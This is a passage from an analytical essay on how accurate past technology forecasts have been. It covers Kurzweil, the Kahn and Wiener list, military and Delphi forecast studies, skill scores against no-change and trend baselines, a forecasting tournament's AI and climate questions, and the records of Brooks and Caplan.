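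He is right that the two measures differ, but his is biased toward the middle of the scale. If three quarters of the assessors call a statement true and a quarter call it false, its average rounds to "weakly true", so a statement counts as true only when almost everyone agrees. Similarly, only 32 statements (30%) came out as false, although half of all grades were "false". Skipped statements are unlikely to have distorted the totals much, because the assessors filled in 86% of the possible grades.

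Armstrong and colleagues thought Kurzweil's predictions were often quite specific and called a score of 42% impressive for 2009. Luu found that the predictions he marked right were mostly dull, such as that there would be no global economic collapse. The prediction that the 2019 assessors rated most accurate, that the human underclass would still be an issue, also fits Luu's view. The one they rated second was better, because few people in 1999 expected that people would use near-unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did.

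### The method, and why it failed for lifespans

Kurzweil bases his forecasts on his "law of accelerating returns". He argues that progress accelerates because people use each generation of technology to build the next. Any single technology eventually slows down, as vacuum tubes did when engineers could no longer shrink them, but the search for a replacement then starts a new burst of growth. Kurzweil says that computing power per dollar has followed a smooth curve since the 1890 US census, through two world wars and the Great Depression. He describes the growth as *doubly* exponential, meaning that the doubling time keeps getting shorter.

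Long-range forecasts of exponential growth depend heavily on the assumed rate. Over 20 years, something that doubles every year grows about a millionfold, while something that doubles every two years grows about a thousandfold. Kurzweil forecast ever-faster growth in computer performance by extrapolating the curve, without examining what was driving it. Luu says that by then engineers widely expected a slowdown, and university courses were teaching students why.

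Lifespans show the method at its worst. In a 2001 essay Kurzweil wrote that medicine had added a few days a year to life expectancy in the eighteenth century, a couple of weeks a year in the nineteenth, and "almost a half a year every year" by the time he was writing. Within ten years, he predicted, it would be adding more than a year every year. That threshold matters because each birthday uses up one year of the life a person has left. If medicine adds *g* years in the same period, then roughly

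$$\text{change in expected years left} = g - 1$$

Once *g* is greater than 1, people gain expected years faster than they use them up, and life expectancy has no limit.

The true value of *g* was much lower than Kurzweil's. Luu puts it at about 0.2 in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up by preventing early deaths, and such gains shrink as fewer early deaths remain to prevent. Since 1950 the trend had been roughly linear or slowing slightly, rather than accelerating.

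In his 1999 book, Kurzweil forecast a life expectancy of "over one hundred" by 2019. American life expectancy was about 77 when the book came out, so it would have had to rise by more than a year annually to reach 100. The actual figure was 78.9, according to *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), and American life expectancy had recently fallen for three years in a row. The prediction was wrong even with reasonable allowance for wording or lateness. In the 15 years to 2016, Kurzweil also postponed his date for unlimited life expectancy by 18 years, from 2011 to 2029.

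Armstrong and colleagues tested the law by asking whether it would have held if history had gone a little differently. It fails as a law covering evolution and all of technology, because a few more meteor strikes could have delayed complex life by millions of years, and a worse Black Death could have delayed industry by centuries. They found it much harder to imagine a recent history in which technological civilisation carried on but computing did not grow exponentially. They concluded that people should trust Kurzweil's model of computing more than his judgement, since the inflated scores he gave himself suggest that he doesn't learn much from his mistakes.

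### Software, hardware and the 2029 date

If Kurzweil's model works best for computing, his software predictions should have done better than those about hardware and biology. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* thought in 2020 that they had. Carbon nanotubes had not replaced silicon in chips, but people were using translation apps in conversation, and glasses could show deaf people live captions of speech. The commenter added that most of the software successes had come only in the previous few years, and that nobody in 1999 could have predicted them by extrapolating from the progress of translation and speech programs.

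The evidence for this pattern is suggestive but thin, because nobody has graded the whole list by category and the commenter picked examples after seeing how they turned out. Kurzweil also missed plenty of software predictions. He expected most people to be dictating their text by 2009, and expected telephones to translate speech early in the century. Luu marked the translating telephone wrong, saying the technology was hopeless in 2010 and still poor in 2022. But many of the software predictions seem to have been late. Speech translation improved greatly after its due date, while life expectancy barely moved.

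Strict grading can hide what a prediction got right. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use. (A neural net is a program that learns from examples, and a genetic algorithm improves candidate solutions by a process like natural selection.) Luu marked this wrong because the word "and" required both to be in wide use. By then neural nets were behind most speech recognition and machine translation, but genetic algorithms remained a niche technique. The grade follows the wording, but it gives Kurzweil no credit for foreseeing the technology behind today's AI.

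His best-known software prediction is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge converses in writing with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil treats a pass as the sign of human-level AI. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 on the prediction, with the winnings to go to charity. Rennie reported in IEEE Spectrum in 2010 that neuroscientists and AI researchers considered the date highly unrealistic, because nobody had more than a vague idea how to build such a machine.

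Those experts now look more wrong than Kurzweil. The deadline is still three years away, and AI systems already hold long, fluent conversations on almost any subject. Kurzweil was less accurate about the method, because he expected researchers to reverse engineer the human brain, whereas today's systems learned mainly from enormous amounts of text. Conversing convincingly is also a narrower ability than doing everything a person can do, so the bet's outcome might not settle when human-level AI arrives.

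Kurzweil's 2029 forecast for AI passing the Turing test has also held up better than the rest of his record would suggest. If his predictions tend to come true ten years late, AI would pass the test in 2039. If change takes twice as long as he expects, counting from 1999, it would pass in 2059. Correcting the 2029 date for his misses on virtual reality and medicine would have made it less accurate.

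### Luu's other futurists

Kurzweil was one of several people in Luu's survey, which started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists so that Luu wouldn't choose the names himself. The physicist and broadcaster Michio Kaku scored 3% on the first part of his 1997 book *Visions*. Patrick Dixon, who wrote the business book *Futurewise* (1998), scored 10%, the highest of those Luu could grade. The predictions of others, such as Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, were mostly too vague to grade.

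For contrast, Luu added some people he remembered as having been right. The programmer Steve Yegge made nine gradable predictions in 2004, mostly about the next five to ten years of computing. Luu gave him 4.5 out of 9, or 50%, and said that a lenient grader might give him 7 or 8. He also admired the correct prediction, in internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s, that the web browser would become a more important platform than any operating system, but the memos contained too few dates to be scored. Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against other people's bold claims.

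Luu thinks the good forecasters knew their subjects in depth and reviewed their mistakes. Yegge, for example, thought readers had scored him too generously. The poor ones knew each subject only superficially and applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth or quantum physics, to everything. Dixon correctly saw that telephone lines were getting cheaper but wrongly concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005, even though he also expected mobile phones to spread quickly. Luu also looked briefly at well-known pessimists, including Paul Ehrlich, and found them no more accurate than the optimists.

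Expertise isn't enough to make a prediction accurate, as Luu admits. Microsoft's Steve Ballmer had excellent information about the industry when he said there was "no chance" of the iPhone winning a significant market share.

The comparison between futurists and insiders is also weaker than it looks from the percentages. Luu chose Yegge and the Microsoft executives because he already thought they had been right, and he acknowledges this could bias the result. Yegge was forecasting his own field, and over a much shorter period than most of the futurists.

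Luu was also the only grader, so nobody knows how far a second one would have agreed with him. He was inconsistent about whether to judge a prediction by its wording or its intent. He accepted Kurzweil's claim that people would be able to give their computers spoken commands, though he said it was really false in spirit, but he rejected other predictions partly because they fell short of Kurzweil's overall vision. He didn't look up the answer for three entries, on nanotechnology and personal flying vehicles, saying that Kurzweil's accuracy was so low that it wouldn't matter. If all three had been right, Kurzweil's score would have risen from 4 out of 59 to 7 out of 62, still only 11%. But a grader who stops checking because he already expects a forecaster to be wrong will tend to miss some correct predictions.

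## Allowing for dates and fields: forecasts by experts and institutions

Asimov, Clarke, Heinlein and Kurzweil wrote mainly for the public. Armies, space agencies and research institutes also publish long-range forecasts, and a few researchers have graded these in bulk. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reviewed earlier assessments before adding their own. The success rate for forecasts more than ten years ahead was 14% in one study and 76% in another. Much of the disagreement comes from how the graders treated dates and what they counted as a technology's arrival. Forecasts about computing have also done much better than forecasts in most other fields.

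### Four sets of grades

In *The Year 2000* (1967), the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports a panel's ratings of these forecasts. The panel judged about 80% of those in computers and communication to be correct, but less than about half in each of the other eight fields.

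Eight judges rated every forecast from 1 to 5, where 1 and 2 meant it had come true, 3 meant "not yet", and 4 and 5 meant it was wrong. A forecast passed if its average was 2 or lower. About 45% of the whole list passed, according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. Direct satellite broadcasts to homes and the pervasive business use of computers were among the best rated, and human hibernation was among the worst. This pass mark is fairly strict, since a forecast rated 2 by six judges and 3 by the other two would fail with an average of 2.25.

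Even so, Kahn and Wiener were probably far too confident. They wrote that they would agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind the list. Muehlhauser considered whether they meant something weaker, but they also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations with implied odds of up to 83%, so the 100 innovations on the main list should have had a better chance than that.

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues paid closer attention to dates. Their work came out of a project for the US Defense Department, which wanted a baseline for judging new forecasting methods. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that the original sample had 310 forecasts that the team could check. The team counted a forecast as a success only if the event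 happened and the predicted year was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. About 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those 11 to 20 years ahead. The second group stops at 20 years because, according to Kott and Perconti, the team removed longer forecasts as outliers.

Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011) checked 18 predictions about the future of mental health care from a 1981 exercise. The exercise used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Nine of the predictions were that something would happen, and nine were that something would not. Thirty years later, 13 (72%) had proved right. Guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the result is probably not luck, but 18 predictions about one profession are a small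 sample.

Kott and Perconti collected 81 forecasts of what military technology would be like in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a news magazine, an army study and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the forecasts, with at least four grading each one. A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had built a complete system and proved it in tests, offered it for sale, or put it into use, even experimentally. Graders could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76.

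Kott and Perconti also report that 89% of the forecasts pointed to a promising direction for research. That is a much weaker test, since a field can attract research money for decades without producing anything that works. Both were senior managers at the Army Research Laboratory, and they conclude that such forecasts can help manage research investments, so it would be useful to have people outside the Army grade the forecasts too.

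### One forecast under two rules

Suppose someone had predicted in 2000 that an army would have driverless lorries in service in 2020. Fye and colleagues would allow an error of 30% of the 20-year span, or 6 years either way, so they would accept any date from 2014 to 2026. Kott and Perconti would require only that somebody had built and tested such a lorry by 2020.

| What happens | Fye and colleagues | Kott and Perconti |
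|---|---|---|
| Tested in 2008, in service in 2010 | Wrong (too early) | Right |
| Tested in 2016, in service in 2019 | Right | Right |
| Tested in 2018, in service in 2030 | Wrong (too late) | Right |
| Tested in 2022, in service in 2024 | Right | Wrong |
| Never built | Wrong | Wrong |

Kott and Perconti's rule is stricter than the other about technologies that arrive a few years late, so leniency about lateness can't explain their high score. But it is more lenient in accepting technologies that arrive far too early, and ones that work in tests but that no army has adopted. They chose this rule because armies often wait for a war before buying new equipment, and they wanted to grade forecasts of technology separately from forecasts of politics.

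Under the other rule, a forecast can oddly count as wrong because the technology arrived early. In 1964 a panel at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, forecast that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984. The bazooka had entered service in 1942, so the forecast, read literally, missed by 42 years. A grader who asked only whether such a weapon existed by 1984 would mark it right. The researchers who checked the forecast suspected that they had misunderstood what the panel meant.

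The rule of Fye and colleagues suits someone deciding when to build a factory. The 14% figure is a good reason to doubt anyone who names a particular year for an AI catastrophe, but it is a poor estimate of the chance that a forecast event will ever happen.

### The same forecasts with and without dates

The two studies graded different forecasts, so their rules account for only part of the gap between 14% and 76%. A later study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), allows a cleaner comparison. Open Philanthropy commissioned it from Mullins, who had worked with Fye. She checked 435 forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, taken from 16 documents, including reports by NASA, the United Nations and the Club of Rome. The forecasts covered population, the economy and the environment as well as technology.

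Under the 30% rule, 35% of all the forecasts and 37% of those about technology succeeded. Mullins then set aside 12 forecasts with extreme errors in their dates, leaving 423. Of these, 152 (36%) came true within the allowed time, and 236 (56%) came true at some point. Ignoring the dates adds 20 percentage points to the score for the same forecasts, about a third of the gap between 14% and 76%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in what researchers counted as an arrival and which forecasts they chose.

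Unlike Fye and colleagues, Mullins found no fall in accuracy at longer horizons. Forecasts of exactly ten years succeeded 34% of the time, and those of more than 20 years 37% of the time. But the 30% rule becomes more lenient as the horizon grows. A ten-year forecast has a window of seven years (the stated year and three on either side), while a 30-year forecast has one of 19 years.

To see how much the windows help, Mullins worked out how often a random guess would succeed if events were spread evenly over 59 years:

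$$\text{chance of success} = \frac{\text{years in the window}}{59}$$

Under the 30% rule, the random guess has a 7/59 (12%) chance of being right for a ten-year forecast and a 19/59 (32%) chance for a 30-year one. A success rate of about 35% at every horizon is therefore well above chance at ten years but only slightly above it at thirty. Averaged over all horizons, the random guess is right 21% of the time under the 30% rule. That would fall to 1.6% if the year had to be exact, and rise to 60% if the error could be as long as the forecast horizon.

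These rough baselines assume that every event eventually happens. More than 40% of the forecast events had not, so the baselines overstate how well a random guess would do. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, did not find them convincing, even though he had commissioned the study. Mullins also concludes that every forecasting method did better than guessing, but her test can't show this. She tested whether any method was clearly *worse* than guessing and found none that was. Expert opinion scored 17%, below the 21% for a guess, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

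Forecasts based on numerical trends did best among the methods with a reasonable sample, at 49%. Fye and colleagues had also found that quantitative methods were the most accurate, but thought that experts were better at predicting *whether* something would happen. Mullins's figures don't support that, since only 19 of 58 expert forecasts had come true at any date, against 52 of 78 based on numerical trends. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND report, though, so their low success rate may reflect one bad report more than a weakness of experts.

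Both teams found that, among events that have happened, forecasters put the date too early about as often as too late. This doesn't clear futurists of the charge that they are too excitable, because it leaves out the events that haven't happened. In Mullins's collection, 187 forecasts had not come true, so they have no actual date to compare. If some of those events eventually happen, it will be long after the forecast dates.

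*A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy* (Finley and Parente, 2019) reports a better result for another Delphi study. In 1987 Parente asked 50 professionals about 31 possible developments in therapy for people with brain injuries. Thirty years later, their forecasts of whether each would happen were about 80% accurate, and their dates were within one to five years of the actual dates. The errors tended to be predictions of things that did not happen. However, Parente was grading his own exercise, and other Delphi exercises have done worse. *Should we trust the oracle?* (Kreling) describes a review that went back to the contributors to a 1969 forecast. Their predictions had been too optimistic, and many had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

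### Why computing was easier to forecast

Kott and Perconti found that forecasts about information technology were much more accurate than forecasts about physical technology. The 38 forecasts about information, such as sensors, cyberattacks and command systems, scored 0.87 on average. The 43 about physical things, such as weapons, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. If a score of at least one half counts as correct, 36 of the 38 information forecasts were correct, compared with 30 of the 43 physical ones. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Albright's panel had found the same pattern in forecasts made a generation earlier, and Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest.

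The military result is a little less solid than it looks from the statistics. Several of the successful forecasts repeat one idea, that commanders would see the whole battlefield on a networked screen, so they are not really separate successes. The information group also includes weapons that fire microwaves or electromagnetic pulses, which many people would call physical. Some of the physical forecasts contradict each other. One source predicted that aircraft would carry powerful lasers by 2020 and another predicted that they would not, and two forecasts about electromagnetic guns conflicted in the same way. Each of these pairs averages about one half whatever happens, but removing all four forecasts would raise the physical average only to about 0.67.

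Albright's explanation is that computing capabilities were rising and costs were falling steadily, and that both trends were already visible in 1967. Cheaper equipment let more people experiment, which kept the trends going. A forecaster could estimate how much computing a given sum would buy in thirty years and then ask what people would do with it, but had no comparable trend to work from for human hibernation.

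Albright's explanation fits the facts, but it is easier to apply in hindsight. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, looked back at Kahn and Wiener's forecasts and pointed out that other fields had been advancing too. Anyone in 1966 who extended the past pace of progress in materials, transport and drugs would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the only field where they would have expected too little. Forecasters needed to know which trends would last, and Albright's explanation gives them no way to work that out.

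Some progress in AI has been as regular as progress in computer chips. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion in 1997. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) treats this as an exception. Most earlier forecasts were about machine intelligence in general, and the paper found no metric for progress towards it, so forecasters had no line to extend. For example, the RAND panel forecast "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would qualify by playing chess better than people, or by doing well only on IQ tests.

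The good record in computing also comes mostly from forecasts of what machines could do and where people would use them. Kott and Perconti deliberately left out their sources' forecasts about how armies would fight. The record therefore gives some support to forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do, provided that those abilities can be measured. Falling chip prices are little help in forecasting how those systems will behave or how people will respond.

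### Technologies that nobody predicted

All these scores start from a list of predictions, so they leave out technologies that arrived but weren't on the list. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, and say it is common in the field. A country that fails to foresee an important weapon may be worse off than one that prepares for a weapon that never comes. The US National Research Council said the purpose of predicting technology is to minimise or eliminate surprise, which a hit rate doesn't measure.

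If a panel named 20 technologies in 2000 and 15 of them arrived by 2020, its hit rate would be 75%. But if 50 equally important technologies arrived in total over those years, the panel would have foreseen only 15 of them, or 30%. It could have raised its hit rate by making only its ten safest predictions, but it would then have foreseen even fewer of the 50.

Leaving out surprises makes forecasters look better informed than they were and biases the record against dramatic predictions. A grader records a failure when someone predicts a great change that doesn't come, but has nothing to mark when a great change comes that nobody predicted, because the people who wrongly expected things to stay roughly the same seldom wrote that down. Mullins's collection contains no forecasts that something would *not* happen by a given date. Half the predictions in the 1981 mental health exercise were of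 that kind, which reduced the problem, but the experts could still be wrong only about developments that somebody had thought to ask about.

Nobody knows how large this bias is. To measure it, people who had not seen the forecasts would have to list the important technologies that arrived in some period, and someone would then have to check how many of them anyone had predicted. Even a long list of surprises would do little to support a particular warning, because nobody had warned about those technologies. But it would be evidence against the assumption that the future turns out to be ordinary when dramatic predictions fail.

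## Comparing with forecasts of no change and steady trends

People who expect things to stay the same seldom write that down, but a grader can do it for them. Almost any dated prediction has a matching no-change forecast, which is that the thing won't have happened by then. Marking both against the same events shows how much the forecaster added. The usual measure is skill:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{hit rate} - \text{baseline rate}}{1 - \text{baseline rate}}$$

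A perfect forecaster has a skill score of 1, one who matches the baseline has 0, and one who does worse has a negative score.

A forecaster with a low hit rate can have more skill than one with a high hit rate. Suppose someone predicts that 100 particular inventions will arrive by 2040, and 40 do. If only 5% of inventions of that kind arrive in such a period, a person choosing at random would have gotten about five right, and the forecaster's skill is (0.40 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05), or about 0.37. Suppose a more cautious forecaster answers 100 questions about whether something will change this year and gets 95 right. If nothing changed in 95 of the cases, anyone could have matched that score by answering "no" every time, so the skill is zero.

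Whether a forecaster appears skilled can depend on the baseline. Someone who had written "no" beside each of the 100 inventions would have been right about 60 of them. Against that baseline, the first forecaster's skill is (0.40 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or −0.5. The forecaster was overconfident in saying that all 100 would arrive. But a list on which 40% of the entries come true, when 5% would be normal, is very useful to anyone deciding what to prepare for, so a warning can be worth acting on even if it is probably wrong.

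### The missing base rate

The 5% in that example is invented, and nobody knows the figure for real predictions. Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were right about 25 of the 62 predictions that Arb's raters considered most difficult, which is also 40%. To measure their skill, someone would need a list of all the equally surprising things a writer might have predicted in 1960, and the share that came true. They did well if that share was 5%, but their skill falls to 0.25 if it was 20%, and to zero if it was 40%.

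Some people guess the base rate. Caplan, in *AI Bet!*, put the base rate for new technologies "grossly overpromising and underdelivering" at 95% or more, but he gave no count of technologies. A reader replied that anyone who applies this rate will always predict "no", and so will be right at least 95% of the time but miss every technology that transforms the world. Those predictions have a skill of zero because they are the same as a forecast of no change.

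History is even less useful for predicting an event that has never happened. In Caplan's bet with Karnofsky, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in some year up to 2044, the world economy is at least four times or at most half its 2024 size. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period, but he should still take the bet if he thinks his chance of winning is better than one in six. The base rate of zero can't settle whether his chance is that high, because any event has a base rate of zero before it first happens.

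Having many forecasters answer the same questions can get around this problem. *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute adjusts scores for how hard each question proved, so that a correct forecast on an easy question earns less credit. Clarke's predictions can't be adjusted this way because no large group of his contemporaries was asked the same questions.

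### A tournament that included the baselines

The same institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, allows a direct comparison. In it, 80 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and 89 experts made forecasts on 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes.

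The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the answers with two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either rule. They did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the third percentile. The median of the combined forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

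This is good evidence for the mundane side, but only over short periods. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so forecasters had little room to beat the simple rules. Three years is also too short for most of the changes that dramatic forecasters have in mind. But Metaculus, a forecasting website, found that its forecasts about AI robustly beat naive ones.

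The tournament's biggest surprises were in AI. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
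| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were too cautious, the superforecasters much more so. A forecast that AI would stay at its 2022 level would have been even worse. But the four results aren't independent, because they all reflect the rapid improvement of language models. A forecaster who underestimated that improvement would have been wrong about all four.

With climate technology, the same people expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts, or 32 and 60 times the actual amount. A forecast of no change from 2022 would have been off by less than 0.01 million tonnes,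 unless capture had fallen since then.

The experts expected more change than the superforecasters both in AI, where this made them more accurate, and in hydrogen and carbon capture, where it made them less accurate. Over all 38 questions the two groups were nearly equally accurate, so neither expecting change nor doubting it gave an overall advantage. Accuracy was also almost unrelated to people's estimates of extinction risk. The next large set of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

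### Brooks's dates and Caplan's bets

The roboticist Rodney Brooks is one of the few sceptics who have made dated predictions. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and human spaceflight, with dates running to 2050. He has graded them every year since, beginning with Brooks (2019), *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*. Most of the predictions are dated "no earlier than" a given year, some "by" a given year, and a few "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

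Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, judged that his predictions had held up pretty well, although he had been slightly too optimistic. That summer, Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, graded seven more predictions ahead of their dates, leaving 19 open and none due before 2030. One of the seven was that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. Some readers took great offence at his pessimism in 2018, but in 2025 the share was below 8.5%.

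Brooks was much more accurate than the companies whose promises he was answering, but he looks less impressive against a no-change baseline. A prediction of "no earlier than 2027" is a no-change forecast for the years before 2027, so he scores the same as the baseline on predictions of this kind. Only his predictions that something will happen by a given date can beat it, and two of the recent ones have gone badly. He expected suborbital tourist flights more often than once a week by 2026, but both companies in the business have paused flights. He also expected a major city to ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and now says this is "in grave danger".

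Brooks also grades his own predictions. In 2018 he predicted that, before 2032, no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose their pick-up and drop-off points. Waymo now runs taxis with nobody at the wheel, but he still counts the prediction as open because remote staff can give the cars instructions and gig workers shut doors that passengers leave open. He correctly notes that the companies promised cars that needed no such help, but a grader who accepted Waymo's service as driverless would probably mark him wrong.

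He judged himself more generously on language models. In 2018 he predicted that a "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts language models as that thing, though he admits he had no idea what it would be. Language models are deep learning systems, so the prediction is correct only if "beyond" means a new use of the technique.

Brooks's biggest surprise was the growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which doesn't affect his score because he had made no prediction about it. SpaceX had launched the rocket 46 times in the eight years before his predictions, and by the start of 2026 the total was 582, a rise he says he certainly didn't foresee. He had also nearly predicted a date for Bitcoin's fall to $200, but left it out because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrencies. That was sensible, and it also shows how much a forecaster's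 record depends on which predictions he publishes.

Caplan's record depends even more on selection. In *Why I Think I Win My Bets*, he credits his wins to "numeracy and normalcy". He starts from long-run averages, treats the latest news as a distraction, and looks for opponents who say this time is different. Before one bet on unemployment, he looked at the American figures back to 1948 and assumed the future would resemble them.

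After Caplan won all of his first 20 bets, a writer at Econlib, an economics site, compared the streak to calling 20 coin tosses in a row, which has odds of about a million to one. A coin toss is the wrong baseline for someone who chooses bets he is likely to win. If each bet had a 90% chance of success, he would win all 20 about 12% of the time, and at 95% he would do so about 36% of the time. In the first bet listed in Caplan (2016), he staked $200 against another man's $1 that Ron Paul would not be the next American president. He needed to be more than 99.5% sure for that to be a good bet.

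Most of the others were at even odds, though, so he did find people willing to make bad bets. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, thinks Caplan's main talent is choosing what to bet on, since people bring him strong, unrealistic opinions that he turns into wagers. A commenter on Gelman's post pointed out that nobody knows how many bets Caplan has turned down. Another thought the stakes were small enough for his opponents to accept a likely loss in order to make a point. Caplan also had some luck. He won a bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left a month into that year.

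The record is good evidence that people who make bold public claims are often wrong, but much weaker evidence that surprising things don't happen. After his 21st betting win, Caplan wrote on Econlib that his "superior sagacity" had not let him foresee the pandemic, the global shutdown or the stock market's recovery, none of which he had bet on.

Betting odds can adjust for how easy a forecast is to get right. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet made in August 2026 on whether American output per person, adjusted for inflation, will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The group expecting such growth staked $60,000, and the sceptics, including the economist Benjamin Moll, staked $240,000. At those odds, the sceptics need a better than 80% chance of winning to expect a profit. A win for them would therefore be stronger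 evidence of good forecasting than a win at even odds, although one bet can't show much either way.

A bet on human survival is even less useful for grading forecasts, because nobody would be left to record the result if humanity died out. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) describes paying Greg Colburn $250, which Colburn will repay as $500 plus inflation if humanity is still around on 1 January 2030.

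### Caplan and GPT-4

Caplan did worse when he applied the same method to AI. In late 2022, ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm. In January 2023, he bet the researcher Matthew Barnett $500 that no AI would get A's on five of his six most recent midterms by January 2029. About three months later, GPT-4 took the same exam and scored 73 out of 100, which was an A and the fourth-highest mark.

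In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote, "Base rates have clearly failed me." He had expected GPT to get something like a C that year and a B in three years. To rule out luck or leaked answers, he tried GPT-4 on an exam for a new course, and it got the top mark in the class. He didn't concede the bet, because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck.

Barnett had made a similar mistake himself. He and another researcher, Tamay Besiroglu, bet that AI would progress more slowly than some people expected. One of them later admitted, in a comment on the prediction-market page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, that he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones. They thought they were betting on normality, but extending past trends would have shown that they were likely to lose unless progress slowed down a lot.

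### Which quantity stays the same?

"No change" can mean several things for something that is already growing. Imagine a country with 100 gigawatts of solar power that added 20% to its total last year and keeps growing at that rate. Forecasts for ten years ahead could hold any of these constant:

| What stays the same | Total after ten years |
|---|---|
| The amount installed | 100 gigawatts |
| The amount added each year (20 gigawatts) | 300 gigawatts |
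| The growth rate (20% a year) | 619 gigawatts |

All three forecasts can sound cautious. For years, the International Energy Agency's main scenarios for solar power were close to the middle row. They showed yearly installations levelling off, but actual installations kept climbing. Similarly, someone who expected SpaceX to launch as many Falcon 9 rockets in the next eight years as in the previous eight would have forecast 92 launches, less than a sixth of the real figure.

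The same choice arises with costs. If a technology gets 10% cheaper every year, it costs about 35% of its original price after ten years, so a no-change forecast is almost three times too high. But the calendar doesn't make anything cheaper by itself. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft production, ties the fall in cost to experience:

$$C = C_0 \left(\frac{Q}{Q_0}\right)^{-b}$$

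Here *C* is the cost of a unit, *Q* is the total number ever produced, and *C*₀ and *Q*₀ are their starting values. The exponent *b* sets how fast costs fall. If it is about 0.32, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%, and three doublings cut it by nearly half. The law gives the same steady decline as a calendar trend when production grows at a steady percentage rate, but costs stall if production does. A forecaster who expected hydrogen to get cheaper just because solar panels had would have overlooked that the saving depends on people building hydrogen plants.

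Trends are still a better baseline than no change for anything that has been moving steadily. They did best in Mullins's collection of long-range forecasts, and in the tournament even the combined judgement of the participants didn't beat them. They are useless for forecasting a first occurrence, such as the first loss of control over an AI system, because there is no past rate to extend. They are also useful only when the measure tracks what matters. Extending the trend in a test score can accurately forecast next year's score but be a poor guide to how much work the system will do.

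Steady trends also complicate the argument that the future will be ordinary. Growth of 20% a year looks unremarkable from one year to the next, but over twenty years it multiplies the starting amount by about 38. In a field that is already changing fast, simply extending the current trend can lead to a forecast of a very different world.

### Newcomb and Rutherford

Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American astronomers of his day, made the most famous failed forecast of no change. His essay on the flying machine first appeared on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew. In the version in his book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, he argued that doubling every dimension of a flying machine increases its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold. Larger machines are therefore at a growing disadvantage, and a machine that carries a man has to be large.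 He noted that the largest flying animal is the condor, which is much lighter than a person and reportedly struggles to take off after a big meal.

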